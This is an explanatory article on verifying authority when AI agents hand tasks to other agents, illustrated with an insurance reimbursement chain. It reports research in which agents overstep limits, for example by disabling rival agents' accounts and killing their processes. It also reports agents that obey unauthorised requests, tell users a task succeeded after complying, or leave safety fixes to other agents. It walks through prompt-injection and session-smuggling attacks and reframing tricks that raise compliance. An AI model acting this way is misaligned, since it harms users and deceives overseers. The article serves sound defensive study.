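# Authority checks when AI agents hand work to one another

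## What happens when one AI agent hands work to another?

An AI agent is a program that uses a language model to decide what to do and then does it through other software, for example by looking up records, sending messages, filing forms or making payments. A chatbot that only answers in text is not an agent in this sense. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains standards for online login, makes the same distinction.

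An agent that divides a task and assigns the parts to other agents is an orchestrator, and the agents that receive the parts are subagents. In a handoff, a sending agent passes a receiving agent a task, a result or a reported approval, which is one agent's statement that somebody else has approved an action. In a longer chain, an agent usually receives a handoff and then sends one. OpenAI's developer guide *Orchestration and handoffs* uses "handoff" more narrowly, for cases where a specialist agent takes over the conversation. It contrasts this with a manager agent that calls specialists as tools and stays responsible for the reply.

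An AI agent that hands over work may pass on very little information. In Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, a subagent normally starts without the user's conversation. According to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*, the main agent writes a message summarising the task, and the subagent works from that message and some standing project files, then returns its own summary. If the user mentioned a spending limit earlier, the subagent may never receive it unless the main agent includes it in the message, so Anthropic advises developers to put any decision the subagent needs directly into that text. Subagents can also start other subagents, down to five levels, so the agent that finally changes a file may be working from a summary of a summary of the user's request.

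When a handoff stays within one product, a single company controls both ends. Agents in different products need a common protocol, and two are in wide use. One is the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic introduced in 2024 to connect AI applications with outside systems (Granados, *MCP 2026 changes the rules*, 2026). An agent can use it to look up an invoice in a billing database, for example. By July 2026, developers were downloading MCP's software kits more than 400 million times a month, according to Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026).

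Google launched the Agent2Agent protocol (A2A) in April 2025 to let agents communicate with each other. An agent publishes a "card" that describes what it can do and how to reach it. Other agents read the card, send tasks and receive results. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack* (2026), more than 150 organisations back A2A, and its first stable version came out in March 2026.

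### One claim, three agents

*Authorization Propagation in Agent2Agent Systems* (Donno, Mehmood and Kralevska, 2026) tests security checks on a workflow, built with synthetic medical data, in which a patient wants an insurer to reimburse the cost of a hospital appointment. The patient authorises one reimbursement of up to 120 euros, and three agents handle it, one each for the patient, the hospital and the insurer. For illustration, suppose the appointment was for physiotherapy on a Tuesday and cost 95 euros.

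The patient here is the principal, the person or organisation that an agent acts for and gets its authority from. The scope of the patient's grant is the set of actions, resources and limits it covers. In the version that Donno and colleagues built, the patient's agent writes the scope as a structured record with a maximum amount, beneficiary, insurance coverage, treatment and permitted action.

The patient's agent sends this record to the hospital's agent and asks it to confirm the treatment and file the claim. The hospital's agent finds the appointment and the invoice, adds its confirmation, and sends a request to the insurer's agent. Under A2A, this is a new request with the hospital's agent as the direct caller. The insurer's agent is therefore dealing with the hospital's agent, although the permission that matters came from another party two steps back.

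The insurer's agent then checks the claim against the policy, approves 95 euros and informs the hospital's agent. The hospital's agent informs the patient's agent, which tells the patient that the money is coming. The patient's agent has had no contact with the insurer, so it has only a report of the approval.

| Agent | What it receives | What it can look up itself | What it has only from others |
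|---|---|---|---|
| Patient's agent | The patient's own words; later, the reported decision | Its conversation with the patient | That the insurer approved the claim, and for how much |
| Hospital's agent | A task and the record of the patient's permission | Appointments and invoices | That the patient agreed, and to what |
| Insurer's agent | The claim, the hospital's confirmation and the record of permission | The policy and earlier claims | That the patient agreed; that the treatment took place |

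The delegation chain is the ordered series of grants from the patient to the patient's agent, then to the hospital's agent, then to the insurer's. In a sound chain, each grant must keep or reduce the scope of the one before it. This rule of narrowing is known in security papers as "attenuation". For example, a hospital's agent with permission to claim up to 120 euros can pass on permission to claim up to 95 euros, but not 150.

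Two of the three agents do not work for the patient. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) places an operator between the human user and the agent. The operator is the organisation that configures the agent, sets its policies and supplies its credentials. The hospital's agent follows the hospital's rules while it carries the patient's authority for one claim. The insurer's agent follows the insurer's rules. The patient's permission determines what the other agents may request in the patient's name, but it does not oblige the insurer to pay.

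### Five questions about one request

When the claim arrives at the insurer's agent, five different things could be wrong with it, and people often run them together under the word "authorised":

1. Who sent this request?
2. Whose authority does it carry?
3. Is the action within that authority?
4. Is the action what the principal meant?
5. Is the content correct?

In security engineering, answering question 1 is called authentication. Deciding whether that party may take the requested action is called authorisation, and it depends on questions 2 and 3. Surapani and colleagues warn that authentication is necessary but does not show that an agent may act for a particular person on a particular task. The last two questions have no settled names, and ordinary access control hardly addresses them.

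Suppose a fault in the hospital's billing run produces a claim that the patient never asked for. The insurer's software confirms beyond doubt that the hospital's agent sent the claim, but the agent didn't have the patient's authority to send it.

If the patient's permission is genuine but the hospital's agent asks for 150 euros, the claim carries the patient's authority only up to 120 euros.

A claim can also stay under the limit but be for the wrong appointment. Suppose the patient had two physiotherapy appointments that week and typed "claim back my physio", meaning Tuesday's, because an employer had already paid for Thursday's. The patient's agent recorded permission for one physiotherapy reimbursement of up to 120 euros, and the hospital's agent claims for Thursday. Every field in the claim matches the record, so comparing the two won't reveal the mistake, which occurred when the patient's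 agent turned the request into a record. South traces this difficulty to the kind of input that agents accept. A click on a form is a clear grant of permission that an auditor can read later, but an agent may have to work out the scope of a permission from free text, a scanned invoice or a forwarded chain of emails.

Finally, suppose the claim is for Tuesday, as the patient meant, but the hospital's agent gives the price as 95 euros when the invoice shows 59. The price is wrong even though nobody has exceeded any permission. *A2A-CaseVerify* (2026), which also uses a healthcare claim as its example, points out that exchanging tasks, messages and documents over the A2A protocol does not establish that the evidence supports the claim.

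A good answer to a later question does not settle the earlier ones. A thief could copy the patient's genuine permission and present it to the insurer for an amount within the limit. The permission would be valid, but the thief would still be an impostor. Reusing a genuine message or permission on an occasion for which nobody issued it is called replay. Donno and colleagues state that knowing the direct caller does not show that the operation is within the original authority, and that valid evidence of authority does not identify whoever is presenting it.

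The questions also require different evidence. Given the right records, software can settle the first three by comparison. The fourth requires the patient, or at least the patient's own words, and the fifth requires the invoice. According to an article from the technical publisher O'Reilly, whose author is developing one of the proposed remedies, current systems can establish which agent is calling and what it may access, but mostly cannot establish whether a particular action derives from the instruction a person gave several agents earlier.

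### Signatures, shared keys and tokens

Programs use cryptographic keys, which are long numbers that nobody can practically guess, to prove who wrote a message. The hospital's agent has two matching keys. It keeps one private and uses it to compute a digital signature from the exact content of a message. Anyone who has the other key, which is public, can check the signature but can't produce a valid one with that key alone. If somebody changes 95 euros to 950 after the agent has signed, the check fails.

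A shared secret key is simpler but proves less. The same key makes and checks the seal on a message, so any party that can check a seal can also make one. If all three agents hold the key, a valid seal on the patient's permission shows only that one of them produced the record in its present form. It does not show which one, or whether the hospital's agent changed the amount. Donno and colleagues demonstrated this weakness on this same workflow.

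A token is a signed data record that a program presents as proof of identity or authority. An authorisation server issues and signs the token after checking who is asking for it and what that party is allowed to have. In the example, the patient could log in to such a server and approve one claim of up to 120 euros. The server would then give the patient's agent a token for that claim, with an expiry time, and the agent would never handle the patient's password. The insurer's software would rely on the signed token rather than on the agent's own statement, provided the insurer accepts that server as an issuer. Systems that accept the same issuer form a trust domain, which usually ends at the edge of one organisation, but this claim crosses from the hospital to the insurer.

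Many tokens work for anyone who holds them, and engineers call these bearer tokens. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 blog post from the US government's standards institute, warns that bearer tokens do not prove the identity of whoever presents them. Neither do API keys, the fixed passwords that programs use to call a service. Both also tend to end up unprotected in configuration files and logs.

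### Delegation and impersonation

The quickest way to give an agent access to an insurance account is to give it the patient's username and password. NIST says this has quickly become common, both at work and at home. This is impersonation as Jones, Nadalin and colleagues define it in *RFC 8693*, the internet standard for exchanging one token for another, because the insurer's system cannot distinguish the agent from the patient. Under delegation, the agent instead keeps its own identity, and the record names both the patient, whose rights are in use, and the agent using them.

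Jones and colleagues also call it impersonation when an authorisation server properly issues a token that names only the patient, even though no password was stolen or borrowed. The server can restrict such a token to certain rights, a short period or a single use. Those limits reduce the damage a faulty agent can do, but the record still names only the patient.

The missing name matters most when something has gone wrong. Three months later, the patient might complain about a 120-euro claim for an appointment that never took place. Under impersonation, the insurer's log shows that the patient logged in and filed it. An investigator cannot tell from the log whether the patient filed the claim by hand, the patient's agent misread an instruction, the hospital's agent used the patient's login, or an agent obeyed a sentence that a stranger planted in an email, an attack called prompt injection.

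The insurer has lost non-repudiation, the ability to hold a party to an action because nobody else could have taken it. NIST names financial transactions and the sharing of health information as areas that depend on it, and a medical reimbursement involves both. If the patient's agent turns out to be faulty, the insurer also cannot revoke its access without locking out the patient, because the two share one login.

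South reports that systems often log an agent's action as if the user had taken it. The white paper's remedy is a credential with separate identifiers for the person and the agent, so that the log records who authorised an action and which running copy of which agent performed it. A token issued under RFC 8693 can hold both identifiers, and those of several agents in a chain, but each authorisation server decides whether to include them.

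## What goes wrong when an agent trusts whoever sent the task?

The problem is older than AI agents. In the late 1970s, a company called Tymshare rented out time on its computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates programs into a form the machine can execute, and name a file to receive debugging output. The compiler kept usage statistics in a file in its own directory, so Tymshare had given it permission to write to any file there, and that included the billing records. One customer named the billing file for the debugging output. Because the compiler had permission to write to that file, the operating system allowed it to overwrite the records.

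Norm Hardy told this story in *The Confused Deputy* (1988), and the title became the name of the problem. A program is a confused deputy when someone who lacks its legitimate power induces it to use that power on their behalf. The compiler had two sources of authority: its own licence to write in its directory and the rights of the customer who ran it. When it opened a file, it had no way to indicate which one it was using.

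Hardy found fault with the obvious fixes. Banning output to the compiler's directory would have blocked some legitimate requests, and a list of sensitive files would have needed updating whenever somebody added one. Tymshare added a command that let the compiler choose between its two authorities, but some applications needed more than two. Hardy preferred to use a "capability", a reference that identifies a file and carries the right to write to it. The customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of typing the file's name. A customer with no right to write to the billing file would have no capability to give for that file.

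In the reimbursement example, the hospital's agent is in much the same position as the compiler. It has the hospital's standing access to the insurer's claims system, which works for every patient, and one patient's permission to file one claim of up to 120 euros. Suppose someone else asks it to file a 400-euro claim in that patient's name. If the agent uses the hospital's login, the insurer's software accepts the claim because that login has permission to file claims. Under Hardy's remedy, the agent would have to use the patient's own permission, which does not cover 400 euros.

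This can happen in more places in a longer chain, because each agent adds its own operator's access and the last agent may see only the caller directly before it. Agents are also easier to confuse than Tymshare's compiler, which took a file name in one fixed place. A language model reads its instructions, the records it looks up and the messages it receives as text, and any of that text can change what it does next.

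### Two demonstrations from 2025

ServiceNow sells software in which companies track IT faults and other internal requests as "tickets". Its Now Assist agents can read and update tickets and call on one another for help. In November 2025, Aaron Costello of the security company AppOmni reported a test with a user who could create tickets but not read other people's. The user put text in a ticket that led an agent working for an administrator to recruit a more powerful agent, and the contents of a confidential ticket ended up where the user could read them. In other tests, Costello got agents to give a user administrator rights and to email data out of the system.

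Unless a company changed the settings, Now Assist agents ran with the access of the person who had started the task, with no check on who had written the text they were acting on. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout. The company told Costello that the agents were behaving as intended, and it clarified its documentation. AppOmni sells a product that monitors for such attacks, but Costello's main advice doesn't depend on it. That advice is to have a person review each use of a powerful tool, and to put agents in separate teams so that a harmless one cannot call on a dangerous one. By default, agents deployed to the same chat channel joined the same team.

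The agent that receives a task can also exploit the trust of the agent that sent it. Researchers at Palo Alto Networks demonstrated this attack in October 2025 and called it agent session smuggling. The A2A protocol lets two agents exchange several messages about one task. In the demonstration, a financial assistant asked a research assistant for news about the AI market. The research assistant, which the researchers had made malicious, slipped in its own requests before returning the news. In one trial, the financial assistant disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and its conversation with the user. In another, it bought ten shares the user had not ordered. An ordinary chat window would have shown the user only the news summary.

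The financial assistant failed to check scope. It had asked the research assistant for news, and that task did not entitle the research assistant to request a share purchase. Cryptographically signed agent cards would keep out impostors, but the researchers note that the cards do not stop an attacker from subverting an agent that others already trust. They recommend that a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel the model cannot influence, and that software compare each incoming request with the purpose of the original task. They had not seen the attack in real use and did not consider it a flaw in A2A itself.

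### How often models obey

Neither demonstration gives a rate or shows whether a model is more likely to obey an agent than a person making the same request. One early experiment seemed to give a clear answer. In *The Dark Side of LLMs*, Lupinacci, Pironti and colleagues (2025) tried to get 18 models, all from November 2024 to July 2025, to install malicious software on a test computer. Seventeen models complied at least once when a user typed the request, 15 when it was hidden in a document, and all 18 when one agent read the document and passed the command to a second agent.

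The last figure is weaker than it looks because only three of the models had resisted either the user or the document, so the evidence that models obey a peer where they would refuse somebody else rests on those three. A model also counted as vulnerable if even one of up to 18 attempts succeeded, and the second agent's only job was to carry out the first agent's commands. The experiment shows that attackers could get past these older models through another agent, not that the models always obeyed other agents.

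Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Operational Reframing and Approval-Framed Delegation in Multi-Agent LLM Safety*, tried to separate the possible causes. They used small or older models and 30 harmful requests. A planner model turned each request into steps, and an executor model received the steps in one of two ways: as an ordinary user message, or with a notice that the planner had "validated and approved" the task. The notice had no consistent effect:

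| Executor model | Complied, ordinary message | Complied, "approved" by planner |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 41% | 43% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 26% | 9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28% | 39% |
| DeepSeek-Chat | 41% | 57% |

With only 30 requests, none of these differences remained statistically significant after Liu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. When the same model served as both planner and executor, the notice raised compliance by 18 to 23 percentage points for GPT, Gemini and DeepSeek, and these increases remained significant after correction. Claude's compliance again fell slightly.

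Changing one sentence in the executor's instructions made a larger difference. When that sentence told the executor to evaluate the task independently, compliance fell from 60% to 13% for the GPT model and from 60% to 23% for DeepSeek. At least for these models, obedience to a planner depended heavily on how the developer had described the planner.

Wording affected compliance even without a second agent. Liu and colleagues rewrote harmful requests as routine work, so that "print the secret payment key" became a check that the key was correctly installed. Over a larger set of 114 requests, this raised compliance by 16 to 24 points for three of the four models and did not change it for Claude. An agent that hands off a task usually rewrites it, and the new version may lack the words that would have made the next agent refuse. A language model judged all the answers, and different judges agreed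 only moderately, so the direction of these effects is more reliable than their exact size.

Where a message appears in the model's input also matters. Across the ten models in *Same Payload, Different Channel* (2026), the same malicious instruction succeeded about 41% of the time in a tool description and 50% to 57% of the time in the system message, where an operator normally sets the rules. If a developer pastes another agent's output into the system message, the model is therefore likely to give it more weight than it deserves.

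Newer models are fairly good at ignoring text that looks like an attack, but they do much worse with a plausible request from someone who has no right to make it. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, tested 16 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, on tasks in simulated everyday apps. In one task, the user chose a new password, and one of the user's contacts then emailed to say that the agent should set a different one. When such a message reached them, agents followed it in 46.2% of runs, compared with 19.5% for instructions planted in a record. The sender's identity made little difference. Adding such a message cut Fable 5.1's success rate from 97% to 46% and GPT-6 Astra's from 91% to 67%. In about half of the runs in which the agent read the message, it complied and then told the user that the task had succeeded.

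Lia and Dipta did not test requests from other AI agents, so the 46.2% figure does not measure how often agents obey their peers. But the omission is the same, because the agents did not establish whether the sender was allowed to change the task. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) reports similar behaviour in live agents that each had an owner. These agents carried out most requests from other people as long as nothing looked harmful. One gave a researcher who was not its owner a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher.

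### Trusting the agents that report back

An orchestrator has to judge what its subagents return, often with only a label to identify each one. In *Trust the Brand, Lose Control*, Mao, Qian and colleagues (2026) built tasks in which one of four subagents pursued a risky goal, such as running a clean-up script that deletes too much. They tested 16 combinations of eight orchestrator models and three agent frameworks. In some tasks they swapped the labels showing whether a subagent came from the orchestrator's model family, which nearly tripled how often the orchestrator obtained the risky subagent's response.

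Even when another subagent contradicted the risky advice, the orchestrator followed that advice in 72.0% of cases on average. The systems that did this most often tended to end with the least harm, so the figure is not a rate of actual damage. Hiding the labels helped more consistently than the other two defences that Mao and colleagues tried. Asking the orchestrator to verify before acting helped only when the framework passed back enough evidence to do so.

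A subagent can also be honest but miss something. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) used Claude Code and OpenAI's programming agent Codex to answer questions from a folder of documents that contained forged records. Every forgery could be spotted because it was older than the record it supposedly corrected and lacked a reference line that all the genuine records had. They compared runs in which the orchestrator read the documents itself with runs in which it had to rely on a subagent.

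| Product and forgery | Wrong answers, orchestrator reads | Wrong answers, weaker subagent reads | Wrong answers, equally strong subagent reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, several forged documents | 1 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, one forged expert's note | 0 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |

In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 was the orchestrator and Claude Haiku 4.5 was the weaker subagent. When Opus 5 opened the forged files itself, it pointed out the missing reference line in all 180 runs. Haiku's reports mentioned the problem in only 96 runs, so in the rest the orchestrator never received that information. The orchestrator still gave the wrong answer in 21 of those 96 runs. It also did about half as much checking when it delegated, with 3.2 rounds of tool use instead of 6.3.

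Delegation made much less difference with forgeries that also fooled the orchestrator when it worked alone. The attack failed in a code repository, where the orchestrator could check a claim with a single search. Plain instructions planted in the documents failed in every set-up Wang and Mannby tested. The orchestrators resisted commands but accepted a subagent's false statement of fact, which raised no question of authority.

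### Failures without an attacker

Agents also overstep when nobody is trying to trick them, as when a coding agent deletes files that its user never mentioned. *Act on Your Behalf, Beyond Your Authorization* (2026) found that agents in its experiments exceeded their authorisation more often under benign pressures than under malicious injections. Across 24 combinations of model settings and agent software, those that consulted the principal more often before finishing exceeded their authority less often. The correlation of −0.57 is fairly strong but doesn't prove that asking reduced the overstepping.

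Teams have a further problem, because each member can stay within its task while nobody takes responsibility for the overall result. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared a single agent with a team of one project manager and eight coders, all running the same Claude model. The agents were told to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost at most $1,000 per patient on average. The data made it impossible to do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and cost.

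Programs built by teams of Claude Mythos Preview agents caught far fewer sepsis patients than programs built by a single agent, a gap of 59 percentage points. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but 5 or less for two less capable models. On a second task, a news recommender that had to trade readership against misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other models had gaps of 12 to 17. A developer therefore can't predict how a team will behave from the strength of the model or from a test on a different task.

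Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis gap to diffusion of responsibility, which psychologists have observed when each bystander leaves it to someone else to help. The project manager divided the program into eight modules and gave one to each coder. Teams were less likely than single agents to run the finished program on real data, so they were less likely to find out that it missed patients. When they did find out, they were less likely to try to fix it. Some agents said the repair was another agent's job, or argued that none was needed.

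In a statistical analysis, testing, noticing and fixing accounted for 84% of the difference between teams and single agents on the sepsis task. On the news task they accounted for only 16%, a result just short of statistical significance. The researchers observed these behaviours rather than assigning them, so neither figure proves that the behaviours caused the difference.

Several obvious remedies did not reliably help:

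- Coders reviewed one another's work, or the manager or dedicated reviewers did so. This was unreliable even when the reviewers had instructions to look for safety problems.
- Every coder was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program.
- Coders had to report any safety concern to the project manager.
- All nine agents shared a group chat. On the sepsis task this helped somewhat with Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview.

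Two measures worked best together. The project manager wrote a safety document for the whole system before dividing the work, and one coder became the safety lead, with permission to change any file. This combination brought the teams back to the level of single agents on the sepsis task, and within a few points of that level on the news task for every model except Opus 4.6. A safety lead alone helped with some models, and the document alone had a modest effect. All the models came from Anthropic, so the results may not apply to other companies' models.

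Strict limits on a subagent keep it from doing harm outside its task, but they also give it a reason to ignore harm it notices there. In the reimbursement example, the hospital's agent might see that an employer had already paid for Thursday's appointment and still file the claim, because that was its task. The insurer's agent would compare the claim with the policy and pay. Giving one agent explicit authority over the final result, on the model of the safety lead, is a better fix than loosening every agent's limits.

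### Lies, lost facts and rival instructions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes three experiments relevant to handoffs. In one, an agent made a series of decisions, such as which of two routes to take, based only on reports from four scripted "scouts". One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent. The reports overlapped, so the agent could have caught the liar by comparing them. At higher lying rates, the Sonnet models' accuracy in choosing routes fell to about 62%, while Claude Mythos 5's stayed near 85%.

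Another experiment tested the opposite skill. Four agents had to choose between two options. The facts they all shared pointed to the wrong one, and each fact that pointed to the right one was known to only one agent. Groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups of the other models. A single agent with all the facts was right almost every time, so the groups were losing information that mattered. Telling agents to be more suspicious would help against the lying scout but would make this problem worse, because the agent with the decisive fact disagrees with everyone else.

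The last experiment involved genuine instructions that conflicted. Three copies of a model were each told to rewrite the same program in a different programming language, and none of them knew about the others. With every model that Anthropic tested, the agents soon concluded that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's processes and disabled one another's accounts. With Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, but most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled. In many of the runs that ended well, the agents worked out that they had conflicting orders and asked for a human to intervene. An agent could not have found the conflict by checking only its own instructions, because they conflicted only with the instructions given to the other agents.

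### Which check was missing

Verifying the sender's identity would have prevented few of these failures, because in most of them the agent knew, or could have known, exactly which party it was dealing with. The table groups the failures by the question nobody asked and matches each with an equivalent mistake in the reimbursement. Some failures could go in more than one row.

| Unasked question | Where it went wrong | The same mistake in the reimbursement |
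|---|---|---|
| Caller: who sent this? | Subagents with swapped labels (Mao and colleagues) | The insurer's agent accepts a claim from an outside agent that calls itself "hospital billing" |
| Origin: whose authority does it carry? | The Tymshare compiler (Hardy); Now Assist (AppOmni); requests from the user's contacts (Lia and Dipta) | The hospital's agent files a claim because a stranger's note in the patient's file asks for one |
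| Scope: is the action within that authority? | Session smuggling (Palo Alto Networks); agents that disabled rivals' accounts (Anthropic) | The patient's agent hands over a full medical history because the hospital's agent asks for it while processing the claim |
| Intent: is this what the principal meant? | Teams that each finished their modules and missed sepsis patients (Srinivasan and colleagues) | The agents claim for Thursday's appointment, and none of them asks whether the patient meant Tuesday's |
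| Content: is it correct? | Forged records in a subagent's report (Wang and Mannby); the lying scout (Anthropic) | The insurer's agent pays 95 euros on the hospital's word when the invoice shows 59 |

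## What must the sending agent confirm before it passes work on?

An agent cannot pass on authority it does not have, so a sending agent should start by checking its own grant. It then needs to check the receiver and the new grant it is about to issue. In order, it should confirm that:

1. its own grant is still in force;
2. that grant covers the task;
3. that grant allows further delegation;
4. the receiving agent is eligible to do the work;
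5. the new grant is no wider than its own;
6. the new grant states its purpose, its expiry and how many further handoffs it allows.

*DelegateGuard* (2026), a proposed security system for agent workflows, turns most of this list into formal rules. An agent cannot issue a new grant if its own is inactive or has no handoffs left, and the new grant must stay within the purpose, data, operations and destinations of the old one. For example, an orchestrator with permission to summarise a confidential contract can create a subagent that only formats the summary and returns it to the user. If the orchestrator also tries to let that subagent send text to an outside web address, the system refuses the delegation.

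The first check must cover more than the expiry date. Surapani and colleagues point out that a task may be complete before its token expires. If the hospital's agent has already filed Tuesday's claim, the patient's permission for one claim has been used, even if the token has days left. The agent may also have changed since the user approved it, for instance by gaining a new tool or saving text from an untrusted web page as an instruction. Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?*, propose that each grant list the changes to the agent that it allows. Any other change would suspend the grant, even if the agent's next action was within the grant's limits.

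One draft internet standard, *OAuth2.0 Extension for Multi-AI Agent Collaboration* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026), leaves the fourth check largely to the sender. The authorisation server checks that a lead agent may request tokens for a group, but the lead agent or an outside service chooses the members. The patient's agent should therefore confirm that it is dealing with the hospital that treated the patient. A2A's signed agent cards help with identity, but they do not limit the authority that the sender passes on (Wei and Xiong, 2026, *Access Control for Agentic AI*).

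The sixth check matters because nobody further along can apply a limit that the sender left out. *Explicit authorization scope improves LLM-based permission checking in coding agents* (2026) tested the automatic checkers that approve or block a coding agent's actions. In one run, the checker in OpenAI's Codex approved 77 of 84 actions that were outside the user's authorisation. Once the researchers added a written statement of the scope, it approved 22. The statements came from the test's answer key, so a real sender writing its own would probably do less well.

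### When a check fails

Suppose the hospital's agent finds that Tuesday's invoice is for 135 euros, but the agent's grant allows a claim of up to 120. The agent can reduce the task and claim 120, ask for more authority, or stop.

Reducing the task is safe only if the patient would still want the smaller version. If the insurer accepts only one claim per appointment, a patient whose claim is reduced to 120 euros might never recover the other 15.

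If the agent asks, its request has to reach someone who can approve it. The patient's agent cannot approve 135 euros, because its own grant also stops at 120, so it has to ask the patient. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026), a proposed architecture for systems of agents, requires a new grant from an independent authority whenever an agent needs wider authority.

The agent should stop if its grant has expired or the patient has withdrawn it, and nobody is available to renew it. It should also report the failed check to the agent that sent the task. Otherwise that agent may assume the claim went through.

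### Narrowing along the chain

The fifth check applies the rule of narrowing. Number the grants in a chain from 0, starting with the one the principal issues, and let Scope(i) be the scope of grant i. The rule is:

Scope(i+1) ⊆ Scope(i)

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the left-hand set is also in the right-hand set. The two sets can be equal.

If every handoff follows the rule, Scope(2) lies within Scope(1), which lies within Scope(0), and so on for a chain of any length. The authority at the end is therefore the intersection of all the grants, meaning the part they have in common:

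Authority at the end = Scope(0) ∩ Scope(1) ∩ … ∩ Scope(n)

In a sound chain, this intersection equals the last grant, Scope(n). The longer formula is useful when an agent has broken the rule. If the hospital's agent turns a grant for 120 euros into one for 150, the intersection is still 120. *Bounded Agents* (2026) uses this calculation to combine grants, but it adds prohibitions together instead of intersecting them. If the patient's agent forbids combining reading medical records with sending outside email, no later agent can drop that ban.

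For the reimbursement, the patient's grant and the two handoffs might look like this. All three grants cover only Tuesday's physiotherapy appointment.

| Grant | Actions | Maximum amount | Expires | Further handoffs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patient to patient's agent | Check the patient's calendar, confirm the treatment, file one claim, settle the claim | 120 euros | Friday, 18:00 | 2 |
| Patient's agent to hospital's agent | Confirm the treatment, file one claim, settle the claim | 120 euros | Friday, 12:00 | 1 |
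| Hospital's agent to insurer's agent | Settle the claim | 95 euros | Thursday, 18:00 | 0 |

The intersection contains the one action that all three grants share, along with the lowest amount and the earliest expiry. The insurer's agent can therefore settle a claim of up to 95 euros until Thursday evening. The patient's agent will never settle the claim itself, but the patient's grant has to include that action so that the agent can pass the permission on.

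The last column limits how many successive handoffs are still allowed, and each handoff lowers it by one. Suppose the hospital sends its claims through an outside billing company. The billing company's agent would receive the task with no handoffs left and could not send it to the insurer, so the patient would have to allow a longer chain. The limit does not restrict how many agents can receive work at each step, so an agent with one handoff left can still give work to fifty receivers.

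Amounts and dates are easy to compare, but descriptions can be harder. For example, the hospital and the insurer need to agree on whether "physiotherapy" falls within "outpatient treatment". *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) leaves each field to decide which terms include which others. Wei and Xiong prove that authority cannot grow along a chain, but their proof requires the credential to contain the actual limits, not just a label such as "claims", and software to check every action against those limits.

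*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) goes further and argues that narrowing rules out the confused deputy, because an agent never has more power than its caller. This holds only if the agent acts under the grant it received. If the hospital's agent files the claim with the hospital's own login instead, narrowing has no effect.

### Limits that run out

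Narrowing works well for expiry dates and permitted actions, which several agents can share without using them up, but narrowing each grant separately doesn't keep total spending within a limit. Suppose the patient allows claims of up to 120 euros in total and has bills from both the hospital and a pharmacy. The patient's agent gives each of their agents a grant for 120 euros. Both grants pass the subset check because neither exceeds the patient's limit. Each agent then claims 120 euros, for a total of 240.

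Each chain is sound, so inspecting either one alone would not reveal the problem. Zhu and Wang (2026) explain in *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* that two agents can hold the same narrow permission when only one of them may use the remaining budget. Putting an amount in a token does not solve this. In *AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, the amount limits spending under that token but does not track a running balance, so the software that runs the agents has to add up the spending.

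One remedy is to split the budget. The patient's agent could give the hospital's agent 95 euros and the pharmacy's agent 25, and keep nothing. The draft by Song and colleagues requires the members' limits to total no more than the group's. The sender must also subtract each share from its own allowance when handing it over, or it could give away the same money twice.

*Concordat* (2026), a software framework for agents, splits budgets this way, but an early version accepted negative amounts. An agent that gave a subagent minus 50 dollars would have increased its own budget by 50 dollars. *Token Budgets* (2026), which catalogues 63 cases of agents exceeding their budgets, uses the Rust programming language to stop a program from copying a budget or spending it after giving it away. This protects only against mistakes with an existing budget, since any code with permission to create budgets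 can still create a new one.

Splitting fails when the sender misjudges the shares. If each agent receives 60 of the patient's 120 euros, the hospital's agent cannot file a 95-euro claim, although the total would cover it. A shared counter avoids this because each agent must reserve an amount before spending it. The hospital's agent reserves 95 euros, which leaves 25, so the counter rejects the pharmacy's request for 40. If the insurer then pays only 80 of the 95 euros, the counter releases the other 15, and the pharmacy's claim fits.

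The counter must check the balance and reserve the money in one step. Otherwise both agents could see 120 euros available and both reserve it. Wei and Xiong prove that with such a counter, spending never exceeds the budget, however many agents share it. But an agent that cannot reach the counter must not spend. Zhu and Wang show that agents cut off from one another can keep spending safely only if they received their own shares in advance. A shared counter therefore suits agents within one organisation, while splitting the budget is easier between companies that have no common system.

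Lost messages can cause overspending even when a budget has been split correctly between agents. In Zhu and Wang's example, agents A and B may each make one payment. B makes its payment. A sends its payment request but gets no reply, so the controlling software treats A as failed and returns its share to the pool. B spends that share too, and then A's original payment goes through, making three payments on a budget for two. The remedy is to keep A's share reserved until there is proof that its payment succeeded or failed, although this means nobody can use the money if no proof arrives.

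A budget for each task does not limit total spending across tasks. Ten tasks with budgets of 120 euros each allow 1,200 euros of spending, so Wei and Xiong also recommend a rolling limit for each principal. Information is harder to total, and Surapani and colleagues warn that an agent may combine several permitted sources and learn something that none of them reveals alone. An insurer's agent might infer a diagnosis from a physiotherapy invoice and a pharmacy bill, each of which the patient was willing to share.

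### Six kinds of delegation

Ibrahim and Li distinguish six kinds of delegation:

| Kind | What the receiver gets | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Full | All of the sender's authority, with no conditions | The patient's agent can do anything in the patient's insurance account |
| Scoped | Only some actions or resources | The hospital's agent can file one claim for Tuesday's appointment |
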